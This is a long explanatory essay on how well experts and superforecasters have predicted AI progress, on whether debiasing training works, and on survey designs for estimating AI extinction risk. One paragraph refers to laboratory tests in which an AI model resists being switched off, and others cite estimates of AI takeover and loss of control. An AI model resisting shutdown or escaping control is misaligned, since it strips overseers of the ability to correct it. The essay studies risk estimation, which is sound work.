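To discount one expert more than another for bias, a listener also needs evidence that the bias affects that expert more, or that the expert would have said the same thing whatever the facts. Showing that the bias exists in people generally isn't enough. Without further evidence, it is only possible that pessimists are drawn to vivid stories or that optimists are thinking wishfully.

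An expert's motives matter most when readers have no other way to judge a claim. Readers of the AI Impacts survey see thousands of numbers without the reasoning behind them, so they have to consider who chose to answer. By contrast, LeCun claims that machines will become intelligent gradually, and anyone can compare that with the pace of progress without asking what he stands to gain.

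## What do forecasts that have come due show about experts' errors?

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but many forecasts about the speed of AI progress have now come due. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) answered 172 questions in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of them had known outcomes, on subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published the scores in September 2025 and summarises them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

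Both domain experts and superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
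| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

How much better the experts did depends on whether the four surprising results were independent. If they were, we could multiply the probabilities in each column. The chance of all four would then be about 1 in 500 according to the experts and 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters, which would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four results. If we treat them as a single event, they favour the experts by only about 2 to 1 at the low end and 4 to 1 at the high end.

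Across all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters did on AI, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

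Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

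### Were the accurate forecasters less worried?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, because low estimates of extinction risk would be more credible if the best short-range forecasters had all given them. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This was a weak test, partly because 38 questions supply less information than the number suggests. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *r* with each other, the questions are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

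*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If errors on different questions have a correlation of only 0.1, 38 questions provide about as much information as eight independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the four AI questions provide less than two independent ones would. These correlations are invented, but someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have done badly on all four AI questions, and someone who happened to be optimistic about them would have seemed very skilled.

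Luck in the accuracy scores also hides real relationships. Suppose that forecasting skill has a true correlation of −0.4 with estimates of extinction risk, so that better forecasters worry less. Suppose also that accuracy scores are noisy enough that the same people's scores on two similar sets of questions would have a correlation of 0.25. The correlation that researchers should expect to see is then

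−0.4 × √0.25 = −0.2

With 100 participants, chance produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction, so a correlation of −0.2 would be barely distinguishable from chance. The tournament's results therefore make a very strong relationship between accuracy and worry unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. It is also unclear why a person's skill at predicting the price of hydrogen should be a good guide to their judgement of AI.

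The tournament did find that participants who best predicted one another's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction from all causes by 2100, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Among superforecasters, the fifth who were most accurate at this put the risk at 0.4%, and the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who predict others' answers well plausibly understand the opposing arguments best.

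A less flattering explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, and most participants gave low estimates. A superforecaster whose own estimate is 0.4% and who assumes everyone agrees will guess close to the group's median of 1% without understanding anyone's arguments, while one whose estimate is 30% will be far off. Even a perfect prediction of what other people believe is not evidence that their beliefs are correct.

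### Eighteen months of forecasts

The XPT forecasts date from before ChatGPT, so they don't show whether forecasters have since adjusted. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the institute's LEAP panel, compared 18 months of more recent forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). By his reckoning, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they said would happen within six months tended to take six to 18.

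| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
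| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's scoring is an informal review by one of the forecasters, and its comparison of experts with company leaders is less reliable than its comparison of experts with superforecasters. The panel's members answered the same questions with numbers, whereas the leaders chose what to predict in public. Fast progress also makes the most optimistic group look accurate, whether or not it has any skill, and the company leaders would have come last if progress had stalled in 2025.

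Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. The second reason looks more like a bias. Benchmark scores were following a kind of curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, but Todd had treated the rise from 2% to 4% as more like one from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

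Even recent forecasts can become outdated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, the testing organisation METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

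### A mathematical problem due around 2050

One milestone in the AI Impacts survey of October 2023 was for AI to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues collected around 250 estimates for each such task. For this one, the average curve reached a 50% probability after 27 years, or about 2050. AI researchers answered a similar question in a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, and their median was later, at about 2054.

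Todd reports that in September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. When he wrote in October, nobody had formally validated the solution, and he thought validation could take several years. By that month, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, it came about 24 years before the date the survey had forecast.

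The match with the survey question may not be exact, because the question ruled out further human input, so a strict comparison depends on how much people guided the AI. But the survey asked when the task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to, so the task would have counted as feasible before it was achieved. Even if people did help, it would be odd to argue that AI will need their help until 2050.

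In 2025 the LEAP panel answered a question that avoids this difficulty, because it also counted AI that substantially helped to solve a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. If the September solution holds, the experts were in one sense right, since they thought the event more likely than not, and any error they made was about timing.

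A 50% date of 2050 also leaves some chance of an early success. Suppose, for simplicity, that the survey's respondents thought a solution equally likely in each year that the problems remained unsolved. The chance of one within the first 2.9 years, the time from the survey to September 2026, would have been

1 − 0.5^(2.9/27) ≈ 7%

So the researchers may have been unlucky rather than badly biased. This was one of 39 tasks in the survey, and if each had a 7% chance of being achieved by now, we should expect about three to have been achieved. A fair test would score all 39 forecasts, because a critic could make the experts' forecasts look too late by picking the most surprising success, or too early by picking a task that robots still can't do.

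### One surprise or a lasting bias?

We can treat a group's average error over some period as the sum of a lasting bias and a surprise that affects everyone in that period. Recruiting more forecasters or adding more questions about the same technology in the same years doesn't help to separate the two, because the same surprise affects all the forecasts. Only forecasts from several periods can show whether the error recurs.

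Forecasts about AI benchmarks have come due fairly often. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' estimates were still too low. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy also found that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress, even in a tournament with prize money.

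Other results don't fit a constant bias. Respondents to one forecasting survey gave a median forecast of 40% for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They were also close on several other benchmarks, though 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Most of the LEAP panel later gave FrontierMath forecasts for 2026 that were below the score AI had reached by the end of 2025. The size of the error on the same benchmark therefore depended on who was asked and for which year.

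AI researchers' older forecasts have held up better than the recent ones. Grace and colleagues noted in their analysis of the 2016 survey that many of its milestones were forecast to occur within a decade and would eventually test the experts' reliability. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts with events after ChatGPT appeared and judged that the researchers had been "just right" overall. For instance, AI had begun to write school essays but could not yet fold laundry. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecasts moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare.

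Some of what looks like pessimism may be overconfidence. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to various questions about AI. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them. These readers were not a sample of AI experts, but if experts' ranges are also too narrow, their overconfidence will look like pessimism when progress is fast and like optimism when it is slow.

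Forecasters respond to evidence, though sometimes only slightly. The LEAP panel rated AI's expected impact by 2040 twice between summer 2025 and spring 2026, using a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

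Together, these results are good evidence that forecasters have tended to underestimate benchmark progress since about 2021. They don't justify moving every expert's forecast for high-level machine intelligence earlier by a fixed number of years, because the error has varied with the group, the task and the period, and some forecasters have already corrected for it.

### Does faster progress mean greater danger?

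The XPT's AI experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, and they also thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely. Their better record on progress doesn't show that their higher estimate of extinction risk is right, because someone can correctly predict how quickly AI will improve and still be wrong about what it will do.

The adversarial collaboration in 2023 shows how little speed alone may matter. Its sceptics' medians were 90% for AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100 and 0.12% for an AI catastrophe by then. Treat these as one person's beliefs, and suppose that only such an advanced AI could cause the catastrophe. Then

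0.12% = 0.9 × *c*

where *c* is the chance of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives. This makes *c* about 0.13%. If rapid progress now convinces the sceptic that advanced AI is certain to arrive by 2100, the estimate of catastrophe rises from 0.12% to 0.13%. The same calculation raises the concerned group's 20% to about 23%. The two sides would still disagree almost as much as before, because their main disagreement was about *c*.

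Speed could also change *c* itself, since fast progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous faults. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in mid-2026 apparently thought so, since their median estimate of the risk of mass deaths from AI was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who accepted both estimates and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk at 6%, then raise it to 10% on learning that progress would be rapid. For that person, an error about speed does lead to an error about danger. But the correction depends on the 2% and 10% estimates, which no benchmark result can confirm.

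Forecasts about AI's effects have a different record from forecasts about its abilities. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been correct, which makes it more puzzling to him that the economy has changed so little. Large economic effects may lag behind AI's abilities. Still, anyone who had inferred the economic effects directly from benchmark scores would have expected too much, and inferring catastrophe from those scores takes more steps and is harder to check.

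### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Apart from those in the 2016 survey, the AI forecasts above came due within about three years. Estimates of extinction risk often run to 2100, so evidence on whether people can predict anything that far ahead has to come from other subjects.

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists for the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not border changes. Accuracy also fell faster over time for border changes, where expertise had given no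 advantage in the shorter-range forecasts.

This is modest evidence that expertise can improve a 25-year forecast. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses, which include small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule. Their test of expertise was also crude, since they counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant subject and saw it as central to their professional identity. They deliberately asked about things that seldom change, choosing only outcomes that had changed in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. AI is much less stable, and scores on FrontierMath went from 2% to 94% in about two years.

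Asking about several periods also allows a check that doesn't require waiting for outcomes. If the chance of an event is *f* each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% chance of nuclear war each year therefore compounds to 63.4% over a century. People who average the yearly figures get 1%, and people who add them get 100%. The same formula applies to AI. Paul Christiano put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. A constant 4% a year would produce 11.5% over three years, so his figures are consistent only if he expected the yearly risk to rise, as he might if he thought AI was becoming more powerful.

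Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as though history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. We can't tell from the scores whether the generalists were wrong to take nuclear war as seriously as they did or the world was lucky.

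## Does training reduce bias, and does the improvement last?

Benjamin Todd traced one of his forecasting errors to misreading a growth curve, and says his forecasts improved after he corrected it. Researchers have tested debiasing programmes, which try to produce such improvements, on thousands of volunteers and students. The best programmes have made people somewhat more accurate for months. But the tests used political forecasts, laboratory puzzles and a business decision, so it is uncertain whether the benefits would carry over to estimates of AI risk.

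### What people learn

Most training programmes begin by naming a bias and giving an example. This does little by itself, according to *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021). Someone can define anchoring and still not notice that a number in a question has influenced their answer.

Programmes therefore usually add practice with feedback. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a brief online version. Participants answer three questions that people often get wrong, read the correct answers and an explanation of the bias behind each mistake, and write a summary of what they learned. In an earlier experiment, this training improved scores on a test of reflective thinking.

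Forecasters also learn to use base rates, meaning how often events of a certain kind happen. To predict whether a prime minister will leave office this year, a trained forecaster first looks up how often prime ministers leave in a given year, then adjusts for specifics such as a recent scandal.

Another technique is to consider the opposite. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested it in 1984 on students who supported or opposed the death penalty. The students read about two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. People tend to find fault with a study whose result they dislike, and asking the students to be fair and objective did not help. It worked better to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. Students asked to be fair probably thought they already were, whereas the second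 instruction gave them something specific to do.

An AI researcher could apply the same question to a laboratory test in which a model resists being switched off. Sceptics who call the test artificial could ask whether they would have thought so if the model had complied, and worried researchers who find it convincing could ask whether they would have found compliance equally convincing as evidence of safety.

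Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) note in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* that the technique can backfire if people list too many counterarguments, possibly because people who struggle to think of a tenth objection take the difficulty as a sign that they were right. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, asking philosophers to consider arguments against their first reaction did not detectably reduce order effects.

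### Training for political forecasters

The largest experiments on training come from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One of the competing university teams, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) reports the first two years. The volunteers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, forecast the answers to questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could update their forecasts throughout.

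The training took about 45 minutes at the start of the first year, and later versions took less than an hour. It taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates. The first year also had an alternative module on imagining different futures and avoiding incoherent probabilities.

The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better, for people with and without the probability training. The tournament's version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and for a yes-or-no question it gives twice the value of the version explained earlier.

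| Year of tournament | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year, and random assignment makes it likely that the training caused it. But the difference was small. The largest gain, in the second year, was about what a forecaster would achieve by giving a 59% probability instead of 56% to whatever turned out to happen. That is still a good result for less than an hour of training, and the benefit lasted through tournament seasons of eight to ten months.

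It is less clear which part of the training helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used. Lower scores are better, and forecasts that relied on comparable past cases averaged 0.17, while those with no box ticked averaged 0.37. Forecasts marked "post-mortem analysis" averaged 1.04, but post-mortems are very unlikely to have caused this, since people usually do them after a forecast has gone wrong. Similarly, comparable cases may be easier to find for questions that are easy to forecast. To test whether a principle itself improved forecasts, the project would have had to teach different principles to different random groups.

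### Teams, talent and practice

Working in a team helped more than training did. The table gives average second-year scores at different times before a question closed. It covers questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
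| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training improved the scores of people working alone by 0.03. Putting untrained people in teams, where they shared news and discussed their reasons, improved theirs by 0.07. Training made no difference to teams' scores in the last week, so the two effects did not simply add together.

The project grouped the most accurate 2% of its first-year participants, the superforecasters, into five teams of 12. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that the superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in the next two years, as they would have if they had just been lucky. But their scores reflect talent, good teammates and hard work together. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question,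 compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project would have had to leave some of its best forecasters working alone to measure the effect of the elite teams.

The effect of practice is harder to judge because nobody assigned practice at random. Returning for another year did not significantly improve accuracy. People who made more forecasts on each question tended to do better, but they may have been more motivated, and those who updated late had seen more news. Training still improved accuracy after Mellers and colleagues allowed for when people forecast and how often they updated. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which analysed 743 of the tournament's participants, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy.

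### Games and videos

The Good Judgment Project measured accuracy, which can improve without any particular bias becoming weaker. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) measured six biases directly before training, immediately afterwards, and two or three months later. The researchers recruited adults in Pittsburgh, most of whom had some college education, and randomly assigned them to play a detective game or watch a video. Both explained three biases and how to avoid them. The game also prompted players to make biased decisions, then gave them personal feedback and practice.

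Each figure below is the average fall in bias since the first test, in standard deviations. A fall of 0.5 counts as medium, and a fall of 0.8 counts as large.

| Bias | Game: at once | Game: later | Video: at once | Video: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error (blaming behaviour on character and overlooking circumstances) | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
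| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection (assuming others think as we do) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness (judging probability by resemblance to a typical case) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

The later test came after eight weeks for the first three biases and twelve for the others. About 240 people finished each laboratory session, and about 80% of them took the later test. Much of the improvement lasted, though the game's effect on confirmation bias and projection roughly halved.

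The lack of an untrained group is a serious weakness. Participants took similar tests three times, and some may have improved because the questions were familiar. They also knew which errors the researchers were looking for. Random assignment makes the comparison between the game and the video more reliable, but the game took about an hour and the video only 30 minutes, so the extra time may account for some of the game's advantage.

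Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, people who had just watched the video scored 69 out of 100 and those who had played the game scored 59, even though the players were better at avoiding the biases. Recognising a bias is evidently a different skill from avoiding it, so a quiz at the end of a course could give a misleading picture of how well the course reduced bias.

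### A decision with no reminder

People who avoid a bias on a bias test may still fall for it at work, where nobody warns them. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this on business students in Paris. The students played the first of the two games and separately solved a case in a regular class. Different staff ran the two sessions, and nobody mentioned a connection.

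The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after take-off in 1986. In it, each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The story and the prize money favoured racing, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail at that temperature.

Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The article describes this as a 29% reduction, but the percentages imply about 19%. Among the 57 students who had trained at least six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. This did not differ significantly from the 56.8% among those who had trained 11 days earlier, but the groups were too small to rule out some fading of the effect.

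Students chose their own training sessions rather than being assigned at random, and those whose session fell before the class counted as trained. Students who chose earlier sessions might already have been better decision-makers, and they did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking. The difference remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the class, who were probably more alike.

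I'm less sure that the result shows a reduction in confirmation bias. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, as expected if they were looking less for confirmation, but they did not give significantly more arguments against it. They were also less confident in their decisions. Since withdrawing was both the cautious choice and the correct one, training that only made people more cautious would have produced the same improvement. The researchers found that lower confidence did not explain the effect, but a second case in which the evidence favoured racing would have tested this explanation better. Even after training, most students made the wrong decision.

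PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, a later article about the research, notes that the findings come from a single field experiment and that other researchers need to replicate them in other domains.

### Reviews and a less encouraging trial

Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that had tested people at least two weeks after training or in realistic situations outside it. They found 12, all of which tested whether the effects lasted, but only one tested whether the effects transferred to a realistic decision. Most found that training games still reduced bias after the delay, but the reviewers concluded that there was insufficient evidence that training would substantially improve real-life decisions. They excluded studies of general performance, so their conclusion isn't evidence against the gains in accuracy that the Good Judgment Project found.

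A larger meta-analysis followed in 2025, covering 54 randomised experiments and almost 11,000 students. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the researchers say training works but its effects are modest. Games worked better than lectures, and teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one. Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. One of the researchers explains in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) that without feedback, people tend to remember only the times they were right.

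Confirmation bias hardly changed in the meta-analysis, which is hard to reconcile with the large improvement among people who played the detective game. Part of that improvement may have come from taking the same kind of test repeatedly. A comparison with an untrained group would have shown whether it did.

One trial that did include an untrained group also covered framing, the bias for which the evidence from AI researchers is strongest. Aczel and colleagues randomly assigned 154 Hungarian university students to no training, a course that made them aware of ten biases, or a course that also had them compare examples of each bias to find what they had in common. The ten biases also included anchoring and overconfidence. Four weeks later, the students who had compared examples did better only on tasks that involved statistical principles, such as the unreliability of small samples. With about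 50 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate effects on the other biases, but it gives no reason to expect that a few hours of teaching would protect AI researchers from framing effects.

### Seeing bias in other people

People detect bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. This makes debiasing harder, because people who believe a warning applies mainly to others have little reason to change their own thinking. It may also explain why Lord and colleagues' instruction to be fair had so little effect.

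Playing the detective game produced a large and lasting fall in the blind spot. This is encouraging, but the blind spot concerns how people rate themselves, and admitting to being as biased as everyone else doesn't make anyone's estimates more accurate. A course could even worsen arguments about AI in the way Yudkowsky warned of, by giving each side more biases to find in the other.

Researchers could measure the blind spot in AI experts without knowing the true risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed by 17 years depending on the format of the question. A future survey could ask respondents how many years the format would shift their own forecast, and how many years it would shift the average respondent's. In a large sample, the average answers to the two questions should be about equal, because both questions are about the same group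 of people. If respondents expected an average shift of two years in themselves and ten in the average respondent, they would be underestimating their own susceptibility, overestimating other people's, or both.

### Would training improve estimates of AI risk?

None of the training experiments described above measured judgements about AI risk. Their tasks had correct answers, and participants usually learned how they had done within minutes or months. Experts get no such feedback on estimates of extinction risk. AI researchers could practise on short-term questions about benchmarks, but that might only improve their predictions about benchmarks.

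The training's advice to look for comparable past cases is also hard to apply. Christiano knew of none for an AI takeover. Both sides in the adversarial collaboration already reasoned from past cases but disagreed about which ones were comparable.

Davies and Roy-Stang suggest interactive tools that would let people sample possible paths for AI development from a probability distribution. Using one might help people better understand what a 5% risk means. They would not learn whether 5% was the right figure, because someone would have had to enter it into the tool.

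Training against overconfidence could greatly inflate very small probabilities. Suppose a course teaches people to move every estimate 5% of the way towards 50%. A concerned researcher's 25% estimate of the chance of extinction would rise to about 26%, while a sceptic's 0.1% would rise to 2.6%, 26 times as high. This habit might improve election forecasts, where people are often too sure of themselves, but it would sharply raise the lowest extinction estimates without any new evidence about AI.

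Framing and order effects, which researchers can most clearly identify without knowing the true risk, are also among the biases that training studies have examined least. The 12 studies in Korteling and colleagues' review described 17 experiments. Ten of these covered confirmation bias, six covered anchoring, and only one covered framing. Order effects do not appear in the review's list.

A trial with AI researchers would need to measure whether training makes their answers less dependent on the wording or order of the questions. It shouldn't count a higher or lower estimate of risk as an improvement, since nobody knows which direction is correct. The organisers could randomly assign researchers to a debiasing course or an equally long course on something else. Some weeks later, in what appeared to be an unrelated survey, they could give half of each group one version of a question and half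 the other. The outcome would be

(*U*₁ − *U*₂) − (*T*₁ − *T*₂)

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the untrained researchers' average answers to the two versions, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the trained researchers' answers. If untrained researchers expected HLMI in 34 years with one format and 17 with the other, and trained researchers expected it in 30 and 22, training would have reduced the gap from 17 years to eight.

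Trained researchers could also close the gap by all giving the same answer, such as 10%, to every question. The organisers should therefore also score the same people's short-range forecasts about AI, to check that they have not become more consistent but less accurate.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than one that only looked for an order effect. If training halved a ten-point effect on estimates of extinction risk, the organisers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. That is more than 3,100 researchers, more than answered the 2023 survey. If training removed the effect completely, about 200 per group would be enough.

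Even if training worked, it would be hard to add to a mass survey. Most of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not answer even a short survey, and fewer still would agree to an hour of training first. Those who did might be unusually interested in AI risk. Training is more practical for a standing panel such as LEAP, whose members can see how their earlier forecasts turned out.

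## Which survey and discussion procedures make estimates more dependable?

Survey organisers who can't train their respondents can still word questions in several ways, ask for the same belief twice, offer familiar risks for comparison, split a forecast into steps or show experts one another's answers. These procedures can expose distorted answers and sometimes correct them, but most can also introduce new distortions.

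### Averaging over several versions

Researchers can test whether wording and question order change answers by assigning them at random. Random assignment also balances the versions across the sample, so no single version determines the overall result. Grace and colleagues followed this approach when they averaged over fixed-year and fixed-probability questions.

The average of two distorted answers can still be wrong. If the best-supported answer is *t*, and the two versions lean by *b*(A) and *b*(B), the average comes to

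*t* + (*b*(A) + *b*(B)) / 2

The two versions' biases cancel out only if they are equal and opposite. If one version raises estimates by two percentage points and the other by eight, the average is five points too high. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger similarly warned that collecting many forecasts seems to imply that the true answer lies among them, when we don't know that it does.

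With very small probabilities, the result also depends on the type of average. Suppose a group's answer is 5% in one format and one in a million in another. The arithmetic mean is about 2.5%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is about 0.02%, less than a hundredth as large. The lower answer has almost no effect on the arithmetic mean, which would still be about 2.5% if that answer were one in a billion. The geometric mean would then fall to about 0.0007%, so it depends heavily on how many zeros people write. Neither average shows which format came closer to the truth, so organisers should publish the result for each format alongside any average.

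### Asking the same person twice

Organisers could ask each expert the same question in two formats, show both answers together and let the expert decide what to change. Experts who are asked only one version cannot see whether their answers to the two would conflict.

Morris (2023) set out the Forecasting Research Institute's plans for later tournaments in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, and a reader suggested a check that would show respondents what their estimates imply. If someone put the risk of extinction from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the survey would show that natural pandemics made up 80% of their biological risk and let them amend the figures.

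There is some reason to expect this to help. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, cite recent evidence that forecasters whose answers are consistent with one another tend to be more accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, studied the effect of correcting inconsistent answers in an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. They asked the analysts how likely a detainee was to belong to each of four tribes. Everyone belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%.

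On average, the estimates added up to 154% among analysts who worked as they liked and 177% among those who had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies recommend for overcoming bias. The technique did not significantly affect accuracy, and the small difference favoured the analysts who had not used it.

The researchers then changed each analyst's answers by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and averaging all 50 analysts' answers reduced it to 9. However, the same adjustment reduced the error of randomly generated answers from 33 points to 21. Much of the improvement therefore required no knowledge. The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that the analysts knew something, because averaging improved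 the ranking from the analysts' answers but not the ranking from the random answers.

Automatically correcting inconsistent estimates can produce an answer that nobody would accept. If one expert put extinction through loss of control at 10% and extinction from AI advances in general at 5%, the smallest correction would set both at 7.5%. That would leave no chance of extinction through terrorism or any other use of AI. It would be better to ask the expert which figure was wrong.

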